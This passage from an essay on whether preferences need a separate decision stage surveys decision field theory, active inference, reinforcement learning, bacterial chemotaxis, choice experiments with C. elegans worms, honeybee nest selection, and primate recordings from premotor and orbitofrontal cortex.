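where $C_j$ is the cost of the movement still to be made, $\lambda$ sets how much differences in cost matter, and $r_j$ is the reward. The fraction is roughly the probability that target $j$ is the cheapest to reach. The other factor is the probability that it pays best. Probability thus acts as the common currency between effort and reward.

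If the mouse's cost is 0.1 for reaching the food and 0.2 for reaching the water, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and there is a 60% chance that water is more rewarding, food is about 1.8 times as desirable as water. As the mouse moves towards the food, the remaining cost of reaching it falls and the cost of reaching the water rises, so food's advantage grows. The mouse can therefore become firmly committed to an option that began with a small advantage, without a separate decision step.

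In these models, planning does not wait for a decision, but some parts remain separate. The model by Christopoulos and colleagues has a field that represents the value of goods, ignoring the effort of getting them. This field is much like the store of values in the good-based model, in which the brain compares goods before planning a movement, but here the motor circuit draws on it continuously. The model's threshold also gives the movement a definite start. In a related model, described in *A neurocomputational theory of action regulation predicts motor behavior*, the movement can start before the winning plan has fully suppressed its rival, and the rival occasionally takes over.

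### Decision field theory

Busemeyer and Townsend (1993), in *Decision Field Theory*, developed a mathematical theory of deliberation in which preferences build up over time. At each moment every option has a strength of preference, which may rise or fall as the person thinks about different features of the options. Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, write the update as

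$$P(t+h) = S\,P(t) + V(t+h).$$

$P(t)$ is the list of preference strengths at time $t$, and $h$ is a small step of time. The matrix $S$ determines how much of each strength carries over to the next step and how much the options inhibit each other. The new input, $V$, is the valence, which measures how each option compares with the average of the others on whatever the person is attending to at that moment. Attention shifts at random, but more often to features that matter more. The person chooses when one option's strength crosses a threshold, or picks the strongest option when a deadline arrives.

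In an example by Busemeyer and Diederich, option A scores 5 on one attribute and 1 on another, while C scores 1 and 5. The first attribute gets 60% of the attention. The model chooses A over C 58% of the time with a low threshold. Making the threshold two and a half times as high raises this to 69%, but the choice takes about six times as long.

With the low threshold, adding option B, which scores 4.9 and 1.1 and is almost a copy of A, makes the model choose C most often, 40% of the time against 31% for A. B is nearly as good as A on A's strong attribute, so A no longer stands out there, while C stands out more than either when attention turns to the other attribute. C's preference strength therefore makes bigger jumps and often crosses a low threshold first. With the high threshold, the model again chooses A more often than C.

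No model in which choice depends only on a single fixed value for each option can produce this reversal. In decision field theory, adding a worse option can even make a similar but better one more popular. Similar options inhibit each other in proportion to their strength, and the worse option's strength becomes negative, so its inhibition boosts the better option. Busemeyer and Diederich report that people's choices show both kinds of effect.

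Decision field theory complements the representation theorems by describing an agent that has internal values throughout but makes choices that don't fit a fixed ranking. Under the theorems, an agent whose choices fit a utility function might have no internal values. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, show that their extension of the theory includes, as a special case, the classic model in which a person adds up the weighted values of an option's attributes.

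Decision field theory still has a decision stage. Preferences change while the person deliberates, until they reach a threshold or a deadline arrives, and then the person chooses. The equation doesn't include the movement that carries out the choice. The whole process could therefore fit between perception and action, where Hurley's "sandwich" model places cognition. The model would have to be extended to let movement begin during deliberation and change the valences.

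In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used dynamical models of decision-making, including decision field theory, to argue that cognition need not be computation over symbols. His best-known example is the governor that James Watt used to regulate steam engines. Its weighted arms rise as the engine turns faster and close the steam valve through a linkage. The arms and the engine's speed affect each other at the same time, with no sequence of steps. A computational governor might instead measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and then adjust the valve.

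The governor shows that a control system can work well without the serial order, but it is a weak model of preference because it controls one valve and never has to give up one good thing for another. Decision field theory handles such trade-offs, but it uses explicit numbers for how good each option is on each attribute. Van Gelder's argument may count against a series of symbolic steps without ruling out states that carry value.

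### Preferences as prior expectations

Active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's framework, treats perception and action as two ways of reducing free energy, the mismatch between what an agent expects and what it senses. The agent can revise its expectations, or it can move so that its senses come to match them. Preferences can take the form of prior expectations. A thirsty animal has a built-in expectation of being well hydrated, which it fulfills by drinking. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) point out that the account doesn't use reward or cost functions, and argue that the best policies correspond to prior expectations about how the world will unfold.

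Priorelli, Stoianov and Pezzulo (2025), in *Embodied decisions as active inference*, applied the framework to choices made during movement. Their simulated agent has an arm with three joints and two buttons to reach for. Fifteen cues appear one after another beside the left or the right button, and the agent has to press the button that it thinks will get more of them. It can start moving whenever it likes. At each step it updates its probabilities, $s$, that each button is the right one:

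$$s_\tau = \sigma\big(k_d \ln s_{\tau-1} + \ln A_c^{\top} o_{c,\tau} + k_h \ln A_h^{\top} o_{h,\tau}\big).$$

The three terms stand for the agent's previous belief, the latest cue, and the movement of its own hand. The matrices $A_c$ and $A_h$ give the probability of each cue and movement depending on which button is correct, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into probabilities. In the simplest version of the rule, if cues appear on the correct side 60% of the time, each cue multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 1.5. Three cues in a row on the same side turn even odds into more than three to one.

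These probabilities drive the hand towards a weighted average of going left, going right and staying still. If $k_h$ is above zero, the agent also treats its hand's movement to the left as evidence that the left button is correct, which makes it more committed to whatever it has started doing. In 100 simulated trials at each spacing, the agent changed its mind 29 times when the buttons were close together, 20 times at a medium distance and 8 times when they were far apart. Experiments on people show a similar effect of distance.

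The agent that decided while moving got a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than one that decided first and then took a fixed time to move. This is partly because it covered some of the distance while it was still collecting evidence. That benefit depends on the layout, since a mouse standing directly between food and water can't get closer to one without moving away from the other. But because the agent treated movement as evidence, it sometimes stuck with the wrong button when the early cues pointed the wrong way.

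Neither button was worth more than the other in these simulations, so they don't test how the agent would handle preferences. Priorelli and colleagues propose giving more valuable targets a stronger prior. If this meant starting with odds of three to one in favour of water, three cues for food would be just enough to overcome it. This would conveniently put evidence and value in the same units, but an observer couldn't tell from the combined odds whether the agent headed for the water because it was likely to be there or because it would be good to have. To find out, the observer would have to vary the mouse's thirst and the reliability of the cues separately.

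The model breaks the serial order, and it also blurs the division between input and output by letting movement feed back into belief. But the agent still consults and revises a single set of probabilities at every step, so the model is not an argument against a central register. The model can look serial or interleaved depending on one parameter. When the researchers made the agent much less eager to move, it behaved almost like a serial agent, waiting until it was nearly certain before it started.

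### Learning values or adjusting a policy

The agents described so far start with their values, or with substitutes for values. Reinforcement learning agents can acquire them in two ways. A value-based agent learns how much reward to expect and bases its behaviour on that. A policy-gradient agent adjusts its behaviour directly, making actions more likely when good results follow them.

For a simple repeated choice, the value-based rule is

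$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha(R - V).$$

$V$ is the expected reward from an option, $R$ is the reward the agent gets, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If a mouse expects nothing from the stream and gets a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 raises $V$ to 0.1. The mouse then needs a rule for turning values into choices. A common one, which *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala* uses to describe animals' choices between two objects, makes the probability of choosing A

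$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(V_A - V_B)}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the animal more likely to take the option with the higher value.

A policy-gradient agent has adjustable parameters, $\theta$, that set the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. One of the oldest methods, REINFORCE, changes them after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

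$R_t$ is the return, the total reward from that point on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The gradient term is the direction to change the parameters to make the action more likely. Suppose one parameter controls whether the mouse goes to the water or the food, and the odds start even. If the mouse goes to the water and gets a return of 1, the parameter rises by 0.05. This raises the probability of going to the water from 50% to about 51%, without the mouse having recorded what water is worth.

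Over many trials, a policy-gradient agent still becomes more likely to choose water over food if water brings a larger return, but its parameter doesn't settle at a value that reflects how much larger. If water always returns 1 and food 0.8, a value-based agent ends up with estimates near 1 and 0.8. After enough training, the policy-gradient agent chooses water almost every time, as it would if food returned nothing.

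Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, proposed adjusting a policy as a minimal model of how animals learn from the consequences of their actions. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, summarise the argument that such models can account for most of the findings researchers usually explain with learned values, while making fewer assumptions. The models also connect what the animal senses directly to what it does, and it is often easier to learn which action is better than exactly how much better it is. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a study of nine mice learning to collect a reward, a REINFORCE-type model fitted the behaviour better than a value-learning model with the same number of free parameters.

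Fox and Loewenstein reply that these methods are not free of value, because they need it for learning. The general formula for improving a policy is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $J$ is the total reward the agent can expect and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The return in REINFORCE is a rough estimate of $Q$ based on a single try. The immediate reward won't generally do instead. If a mouse has to go through an empty tunnel to reach the stream, entering the tunnel brings no reward, and an agent that learned only from immediate rewards would never learn to enter it. The distinction is easy to miss because many experiments offer a single choice followed at once by a reward, in which case the expected reward and the value are the same.

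On this account, the value-based agent stores values and works out a policy from them when it acts, while the policy-gradient agent stores a policy and uses each estimate of value only long enough to update it. REINFORCE has to store a record of the whole trip through the tunnel until the return is known, whereas a value-based agent can update after every step by comparing its estimate for one place with the reward it gets and its estimate for the next. Fox and Loewenstein concede that some policy-gradient methods keep a running trace of recent actions and never represent value directly, though one could still calculate it from what they store.

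Their argument is strong as a claim about learning. Calling the return a representation of value is more debatable, because it totals rewards the agent has already received and plays no part in the choice that led to them. On Spurrett's view, learning from reward is evaluative either way. But the return isn't a preference in his sense, because it comes too late to help determine the action. The policy may not be a preference either, because it doesn't record how much better one action is than another.

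In practice, many policy-gradient methods do keep a value estimate while they train. They subtract it from the return, so that an action becomes more likely only if it turns out better than expected:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(R_t - V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This makes learning less erratic. Engineers call the policy the actor and the value estimate the critic. After training, they can delete the critic, and the actor will choose as before without using a value for any of its options. An animal that keeps learning throughout its life still needs evaluation, but it may need it only after it has acted.

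## Bacteria, worms and bee swarms

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no nervous system, but in water that is acidic at one end and alkaline at the other, it gathers somewhere in between. It swims in fairly straight runs, broken up by tumbles that leave it facing a random direction. It tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so its runs in good directions last longer.

Receptors in the cell's membrane control the tumbling. When conditions get worse, they make the enzyme CheA more active. CheA activates the small protein CheY, which binds to the motors that drive the cell's flagella and makes a tumble more likely. The receptors also adjust to any steady condition, which gives the cell a short memory, so its tumbling depends on how conditions compare with those of a moment ago.

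Of the two most common receptors, Tar responds to an increase in acidity as it would to food, while Tsr responds as it would to a repellent. In experiments reported in *Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors*, *E. coli* without Tar swam away from acid, cells without Tsr swam towards it, and cells without either receptor didn't respond. Tsr's effect was much stronger in fairly acidic water, around pH 5, than between pH 6 and 7. A normal cell has both receptors, so the further it swims into the acid, the more their combined effect discourages it from continuing.

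In *Behaviors and Strategies of Bacterial Navigation in Chemical and Nonchemical Gradients*, Hu and Tu (2014) modelled the pH at which the opposing effects of the Tar and Tsr receptors cancel out. This preferred pH depends on the logarithm of the ratio of Tar to Tsr, so each doubling of Tar relative to Tsr should move it by about the same amount towards acid. It results from how many receptors of each type the cell has, and isn't stored anywhere in the cell. Another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, also has receptors with opposite responses to acidity and collects at an intermediate pH, according to *Systematic mapping of chemoreceptor specificities for Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

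### Does a bacterium prefer a certain acidity?

*E. coli* reliably moves to a certain pH whether it starts above or below it, so it has a preference if a preference is a pattern in choices. There is no reason to think it has a preference in the sense of a comparative judgement, like Ann's about the mountains and the sea.

Spurrett's sense is harder to apply, because it requires an internal state that carries the value of an action and helps determine whether it happens. The set point doesn't qualify, since no state in the cell represents it. CheA's activity is a better candidate, because it is low when the current direction has been leading somewhere better, and it affects whether the cell keeps going. It is also a rudimentary common currency, since acidity, temperature and nutrients all influence tumbling through this enzyme. Paulick, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mechanism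 of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli* that receptors of different types form mixed clusters, whose output depends on the sum of the effects on their members.

I would count CheA's activity as a preference only in a minimal sense, as a signal of whether it is worth carrying on. The receptors adjust to steady conditions, so CheA's activity indicates whether conditions are improving rather than how good they are, and when nothing is changing it is much the same in a good place as in a bad one. The cell also has only one use for this information, which is to tumble or not. Spurrett expects preferences to be useful where body parts have alternative uses, and a flagellum has hardly any.

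The cell's response to temperature shows how much such a signal can depend on context. In plain liquid, the bacteria that Paulick and colleagues studied always headed for warmth, though less strongly at high temperatures. After getting used to the nutrient serine, they gathered at an intermediate temperature, close to where they grow best with serine present. After getting used to moderate amounts of both serine and a substitute for the nutrient aspartate, they stopped responding to temperature. Because these responses depend on nutrients, a ranking of temperatures alone would not describe them.

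*E. coli* has its values built into its sensors and has no stage at which it compares options. But its signals still run in order from receptor to enzyme to motor, through a bottleneck. So an organism can have values built into its senses and still follow quite a strict sequence from input to output.

### A worm between two streams of food

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. It eats bacteria, and some kinds make it grow faster than others. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, tested whether its choices between two of these foods satisfy GARP, the condition that choices must meet for some utility function to fit them.

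A vacuum clamp held each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid. One stream carried *Comamonas*, the better food, and the other carried *Bacillus simplex*, which supports slower growth. The worm could swing its head from one stream to the other. It swallows by contracting its throat, and electrodes recorded each contraction while a camera showed which stream its mouth was in.

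The contractions served as money. If the bacteria in a stream are twice as dense, the worm gets twice as much food from each contraction, so the price is half as high. A contraction in one stream is also a contraction not made in the other, which supplies the trade-off that a budget would impose on a shopper. If $d_H$ and $d_M$ are the densities of the better and poorer foods, and $f$ is the share of contractions made in the better one, the worm consumes

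$$q_H = f\,d_H, \qquad q_M = (1-f)\,d_M,$$

and its budget is

$$\frac{q_H}{d_H} + \frac{q_M}{d_M} = 1.$$

Using shares avoided the problem that some worms swallowed much more often than others.

Katzen and colleagues offered seven combinations of densities. Each worm got only one combination, for 12 minutes, so that it would not become full and change its preferences. Some worms had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods, while the others, the untrained group, had been living on ordinary laboratory bacteria.

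Both groups preferred the better food when the densities were equal, and the trained worms preferred it more strongly. Both groups ate more from a stream as it became relatively denser, and when the better food was very dilute, they made most of their contractions in the poorer one. The worms' choices, averaged for each combination of densities, did not violate GARP in either group.

### How much the worms' success shows

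This result is weak evidence, because worms choosing at random would pass the seven-combination test 87% of the time, by Katzen and colleagues' calculation. They used the worms' response to prices to predict what they would choose in a harder test with eleven combinations, which other researchers have used with children and with patients who have frontal-lobe damage. Random choosers would pass that test only 6% of the time. The predicted choices passed, with an estimated probability of at least 98% after allowing for variation, but no worm took the harder test.

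The analysis also describes an average worm. Each animal faced only one combination of densities, so no individual could show inconsistent preferences. Averages across worms with different tastes could be consistent, or they could be inconsistent even if each worm's preferences were consistent.

There is a more basic reason for caution. Katzen and colleagues prove that worms are certain to pass this kind of test if the share $f$ never falls when the better food gets relatively cheaper. Very simple behaviour meets this condition. Imagine a worm that can't taste anything and swings its head evenly, making half its contractions in each stream. Suppose the better food has a density of 1 and the poorer food 2, and then the densities are swapped. The worm eats 0.5 units of the better food and 1 of the poorer, then 1 and 0.5. At the original densities, the second bundle would have required

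$$\frac{1}{1} + \frac{0.5}{2} = 1.25$$

times its budget. The first bundle would also have been too expensive after the swap, so there is no contradiction. This tasteless worm passes GARP at any densities, and its choices fit a utility function, the product of the amounts it eats of the two foods.

To violate GARP, a worm would have to shift towards a food as that food became relatively more dilute. If the imaginary worm made 80% of its contractions in whichever stream was more dilute, it would eat 0.8 units of the first food and 0.4 of the second, then 0.4 and 0.8 when the densities were swapped. Each time, it could have eaten the other combination with only four-fifths of its contractions, so its choices would violate GARP.

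The real worms' choices changed with food density and training, which is evidence that they adjusted and learned in ways the tasteless worm did not. Passing GARP adds little to that evidence, and it does not help locate a value inside the worm.

### Head bends and the fitted utility

Katzen and colleagues also fitted a utility function that economists often use for human shoppers:

$$U(q_H,q_M) = \big(\beta q_H^{\rho} + (1-\beta)q_M^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}.$$

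Here $\beta$ is the weight on the better food, and $\rho$ measures how readily one food can replace the other. Both were higher after training. It isn't clear what the worms gain by maximising this function. If they had been maximising the total amount they ate, the amount of the better food, or a simple estimate of their growth, they would have stayed in one stream as far as they could, but they usually ate some of both. They may benefit from variety or from checking the other stream. They may also just be unable to stop their heads from swinging across the border, in which case part of the fitted utility describes the mechanics of their head movements.

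How the worms chose is more informative about decision stages. They swallowed at nearly the same rate in both foods, so what they ate depended on how long their heads spent in each stream. A crawling worm bends its head from side to side, and these worms bent further towards the food they preferred. Their choice consisted of many small adjustments to a movement already under way. Nothing in their behaviour suggests that they settled on a food and then went to get it, although they were clamped in place and could not have gone to it.

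To look for the values behind these movements, the researchers recorded from AWC, a type of smell-sensing neuron known to affect head bends. AWC became active when food was taken away, and more so when it was the better food. It also became active when the poorer food replaced the better one, and training strengthened this response. AWC responded within seconds, fast enough to affect individual bends. Artificially activating AWC cuts a bend short, so its response could plausibly keep the head from swinging too far into the poorer stream. Mutants with impaired AWC neurons still preferred the better food but showed no detectable effect of training. The mutation also impairs another type of sensory neuron, ASE, so the result doesn't establish that AWC alone is responsible for what worms learn.

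AWC's activity did not rise and fall with the fitted utility across the seven combinations of densities, as it should have if AWC represented the worm's utility. It also didn't correlate with the worms' preference for the better food, or with any other measure of value the researchers tried. AWC responded most when the two foods were about equally dense and density was therefore no help in telling which was better. Katzen and colleagues suggest that AWC signals changes in the relative quality of food, as learned from experience.

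AWC therefore need not represent the utility, even though the worm's choices fit a utility function and AWC responds to food quality. The fitted utility may not correspond to anything in the worm. But the recordings don't rule out an internal utility. They covered only one of twelve pairs of food-sensing neurons, in worms held still and not eating. Each comparison had only seven points, so a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. Values might exist in the combined activity of many neurons, or in neurons closer to the muscles.

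Haley and Chalasani (2024), in *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*, report that activity in a worm's sensory neurons doesn't predict exactly when it will change direction. Activity in AVA, a pair of neurons that help command movement, does track when the worm starts and stops reversing. They conclude that the decision to turn arises in between, where neurons combine sensory signals with the ongoing state of the network. A defender of the serial model could call this a small decision stage. But some of the motor neurons that help steer the worm's neck also combine smell or taste with information about its own movement. The worm seems to have something between input and output for turning round, but the division is less clear for steering.

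### Why some worms choose inconsistently

Worms are not always consistent. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) let groups of 100 to 200 worms move freely towards either of two substances on a dish. They tested all 378 pairs of options, drawn from seven attractive chemicals at various strengths and a neutral liquid. Over 85% of the time, the worms preferred the option that was more attractive when tested alone.

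Iwanir and colleagues then looked for circular preferences among sets of three options, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Of the 243 sets that combined three different substances and gave statistically clear results, 3% were fully circular. They estimate that around 10–15% of cases overall were intransitive, but warn that this figure depends heavily on which substances they tested and how much data they had.

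In one very reliable circle, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can have circular preferences even if each of its members is consistent, as sometimes happens with voters, so the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most now chose diacetyl, so a stable minority with different tastes did not explain the circle.

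The cause was mainly in AWA, another pair of smell neurons. When the air contained a moderate amount of diacetyl, worms that normally approached trimethylthiazole avoided it. Trimethylthiazole in the air didn't reduce their attraction to diacetyl. Diacetyl reduced AWA's response to trimethylthiazole, and mutants without the diacetyl receptor on AWA kept approaching trimethylthiazole even when diacetyl was present. One could therefore argue that the worms were consistent, because to a worm, trimethylthiazole near diacetyl is a different option from trimethylthiazole near alcohol. Their ranking would then hold, but only if the value of each option can depend on what else is available.

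In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019) tested that kind of dependence directly. They gave groups of 200 to 400 worms a choice between two smells, then added a third at different strengths to see whether it changed the worms' preference between the original two. It usually didn't, except when the third smell activated a neuron that also sensed the more attractive smell but not the less attractive one. For example, worms sense benzaldehyde with both AWC neurons and pyrazine with the AWA neurons. Adding butanone, which only one of the AWC neurons senses, made benzaldehyde less popular relative to pyrazine.

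Cohen and colleagues explain this with a model in which each neuron scales down its response to one smell when it also senses others. A simplified version, with invented numbers, is

$$\text{response} = \frac{\text{strength of the smell}}{1 + \text{total strength of the smells sensed by that neuron}}.$$

Suppose smell A has a strength of 3 and smell B a strength of 2, and different neurons sense them. The responses are $3/4 = 0.75$ and $2/3 \approx 0.67$, so the worm prefers A. Now add smell C, with a strength of 1, which only A's neuron senses. The response to A falls to $3/5 = 0.60$, so the worm prefers B. If both neurons sensed C, the response to B would also fall, to $2/4 = 0.50$, and the worm would still prefer A.

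The model fits some further experiments. Mutants in which both AWC neurons could sense butanone reversed their preferences at lower butanone concentrations. Smells that more neurons sensed were harder to disrupt. The model also predicted a new violation involving the other AWC neuron, and this violation appeared when the third smell was strong enough. Cohen and colleagues chose their combinations to test this explanation, so the share that caused violations is not an estimate of how often worms are inconsistent in general.

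We would expect these inconsistencies from Spurrett's point about efficient coding, since neurons with a limited range respond to an option relative to its surroundings. The inconsistencies are also evidence that the sensors do part of the valuing, but they aren't evidence against a central register. If the same overlapping neurons fed a perfect comparator in the worm's head, it would receive 0.60 for A and 0.67 for B and make the same mistake.

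These studies are consistent with the worms' success on GARP. That test used two foods at varying densities, so it could not have revealed circular preferences among three smells or the effect of adding a third option.

### How a swarm chooses a nest

When a honeybee colony divides, thousands of bees leave with the old queen and hang in a cluster while a few hundred scouts search for a new home. A scout that finds a suitable hollow returns and performs a waggle dance that shows where the hollow is. She dances longer for a better site, so good sites attract more recruits, who inspect them and may dance in turn. Each scout dances less after each trip and eventually stops, so a site loses support unless more scouts begin dancing for it.

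In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley and colleagues (2012) showed that scouts also suppress each other's dances. A scout sometimes butts a dancer with her head while giving a short, vibrating beep, which makes the dancer more likely to stop. The researchers gave swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour. Dancers received these stop signals mainly from scouts that had visited the other box.

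The stop signals have the same role as the inhibition between the food and water cells in the interleaved mouse. In the researchers' mathematical model, stop signals can break a tie between two equally good sites, where the swarm could otherwise get stuck. When enough scouts have gathered at one site, they return and rouse the other bees, and the whole swarm flies there.

No bee needs to visit every site or know how much support each one has. A scout can judge a single hollow and dance accordingly. Scouts therefore need a roughly shared scale for judging sites, but the swarm doesn't need to bring their judgements together in one place, because it compares sites through scouts recruiting and interrupting one another.

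The swarm still decides and acts largely in sequence. It hangs in place for hours or days while the scouts compete, and takes off only once they have largely settled on a site. The swarm's behavior also doesn't show how a scout judges a hollow. She may use a central register in her own brain, in which case the swarm distributes the comparison between sites but not the valuing of each one.

### From small systems to larger brains

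If a worm with 302 neurons can respond sensibly to price and quality by adjusting its head bends, and a swarm can pick a nest without any bee comparing the sites, then not every kind of sensible choice needs a separate decision stage or a central register. Inferring that larger brains work the same way is much riskier.

A worm has so few neurons that many have to do several jobs, which may be partly why its smell neurons mix sensing with valuing. A mammal has millions more neurons and could devote some to a specialised system for comparing options. It also has many more possible actions to coordinate, which could make such a system more useful. Iwanir and colleagues point out that mammalian brains are organised very differently, and that inconsistent choices in mammals may come from interactions between brain regions instead of from single sensory neurons.

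## Recordings from brains and interventions on them

In mammals, the leading candidate for a specialised system that compares options is the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eye sockets. The activity of many cells there varies with the value of things the animal could get. But value also affects cells that control eye and arm movements, and some neuroscientists think options compete among those cells instead.

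### Affordance competition and the good-based model

Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis concerns how an animal chooses among affordances, which are opportunities for action in its surroundings, such as a branch it could grasp. Traditional theories hold that the brain selects an action before specifying its details, such as the direction of a reach. Cisek and Kalaska (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, propose that the brain does both at once during natural behaviour.

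When an animal uses vision to guide a movement, signals pass from the visual cortex through the parietal cortex to the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. Cisek and Kalaska propose that the brain partly prepares several movements as these signals travel, and that the movements compete as they do in Cisek's computer model. The prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain) and other parts of the brain bias the competition with information about rewards, drawbacks and risks. A thirsty mouse with food on its left and water on its right would partly prepare to run both ways, and its thirst would strengthen the preparation to run right.

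In the neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's good-based model, the comparison happens earlier. The brain gives each good a value that doesn't depend on where the good is, compares the values, and chooses one good before planning a movement. The mouse would choose water before working out which way to run. Padoa-Schioppa and Conen (2017), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex*, propose that a circuit within the orbitofrontal cortex makes the decision. For choices between goods, this would be a separate decision stage, and the circuit would be something like a central register.

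If the good-based model is right, some cells should respond to the value of water the same way whether the water is on the left or the right. Recordings should also show which good the animal has chosen before they show which way it will move. If affordance competition is right, the brain should prepare several movements before the choice is made, and value should affect how strongly the brain prepares each one.

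Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex don't show on their own whether preferences need a separate decision stage, because Cisek and Kalaska, like Padoa-Schioppa, think this region estimates the value of goods. Cisek and Kalaska think these estimates bias a competition between possible movements, whereas Padoa-Schioppa thinks the brain chooses between the goods before it selects a movement.

### Two planned reaches, or one at a time

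Cisek and Kalaska tested the prediction about preparation in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005). They showed a monkey two possible targets in opposite directions, then removed them. After a delay, a colour cue indicated which target was correct, and a further signal prompted the monkey to reach for it. The monkey could have remembered the two locations and planned nothing until the colour appeared.

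While a monkey waited for a colour cue to show which of two targets to reach for, its premotor cortex seemed to prepare both reaches. Of the cells that were active in the task and favoured a particular direction, 43% fired if one of the targets was near that direction. Together they produced two signals, one for each reach, which lasted through the delay. After the colour cue, the signal for the correct reach grew and the other faded. The cells responded to the targets' locations in about 70 milliseconds, but their activity took 110 to 130 milliseconds to begin predicting the monkey's choice. Their activity also predicted its mistakes.

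These signals were averages over many trials. If a monkey planned a left reach on some trials and a right reach on others, the average would show both plans, even though the monkey never had both at once. Cisek and Kalaska used a statistical check for this. But Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, simulated a monkey that nearly always started by planning a reach to the same target. The check wrongly indicated that this monkey had both plans at once.

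Dekleva and colleagues then used grids of 96 electrodes to record from many cells at once in two macaques, which let them read the monkeys' plans on individual trials. When there was only one target, they could identify the direction of the reach from activity during the delay 97% of the time in one monkey and 98% in the other. When there were two targets, the activity nearly always looked like a plan for just one of them. The researchers also scored how much the activity resembled both plans at once. In simulations of monkeys that prepared both reaches, 84% and 87% of the scores were above a threshold. In the real monkeys, only 6% and 3% were above it, not much more than when there was a single target.

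This is better evidence than the averages, and it counts against the idea that movement plans compete side by side, at least in this task. Its implications for the serial model are less clear. The monkeys began planning before they knew which target was correct. A defender of the serial model could reply that they guessed, planned a reach to match the guess, and decided again when the cue appeared, so the steps still followed the traditional order.

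The targets in these experiments didn't differ in value in any obvious way, so the results provide little direct evidence about preferences. But Dekleva and colleagues left out the cue on about a tenth of the two-target trials and let the monkeys reach for either target. The monkeys' first plan strongly predicted which one they reached for, so whatever made them favour one target was already affecting their preparation well before they moved.

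### Reward signals in the eye-movement system

In 1999, Platt and Glimcher reported that expected reward affects cells in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex that helps direct the eyes. Monkeys in such experiments choose by looking at a target. According to Cisek and Kalaska, the cells' activity depended on the size of the reward and the probability that the monkey would select the eye movement. This probability also affects cells in the superior colliculus, which is only two synapses from the motor neurons that move the eyes.

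In several of these areas, the same cells seem to reflect the evidence for a choice at first and the details of the movement later. This fits Spurrett's suggestion that a preference could simply be a difference in activity between circuits that control movements.

The timing of neural responses is also hard to reconcile with a simple sequence from perception to decision to movement. The frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements, respond to a flash of light in as little as 50 milliseconds, before some visual areas do. In another experiment, monkeys had to hold or release a lever depending on whether pictures matched, and premotor cells reflected the decision earlier than prefrontal cells. An early response to a flash could just be a visual response in an unexpected place. Cisek and Kalaska answer that early premotor responses depend on what the animal needs to know. When a monkey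 made a mistake, the experimenters repeated the same target on the next trial, and the monkey learned to expect this. On these repeated trials, some premotor cells that normally responded to the target did not, while others were already active before it appeared.

These findings are stronger evidence against a sharp division between input and output than for any particular account of preferences. The lever task, for example, involved applying a rule. *The utility of goods or actions* (Petracca, 2022) traces the action-based model of economic choice to Glimcher, and reports that recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex have since led to claims that the good-based model has better support.

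### Juice values in the orbitofrontal cortex

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, gave monkeys choices between different juices in varying amounts. The amounts at which a monkey switches from one juice to the other give an exchange rate between them. As a hypothetical example, if a monkey is indifferent between one drop of apple juice and three drops of grape juice, then a drop of apple is worth three drops of grape to it.

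Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of cells. "Offer value" cells respond to the value of one particular juice on offer, "chosen value" cells to the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and "taste" cells to which juice it takes. With the invented exchange rate, cells of each type would respond to these quantities:

| Offer | Choice | Offer value (apple) | Chosen value | Taste (apple) |
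|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apple or 2 grape | Apple | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 apple or 5 grape | Grape | 3 | 5 | No |

None of these responses depended on which side the juice was on or which way the monkey had to look to get it. The good-based model predicts this. Together, the cells also represent both the inputs a comparison would need and the result it would produce, so they could be parts of a circuit that makes the choice.

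*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes another property of these cells, menu invariance, which means that a cell's response to the value of apple juice doesn't depend on whether the alternative is grape juice or water. If an animal's choices depend only on values like this, those choices must be transitive, because each good has the same value in every comparison. The smell neurons that made worms' choices inconsistent lacked this property.

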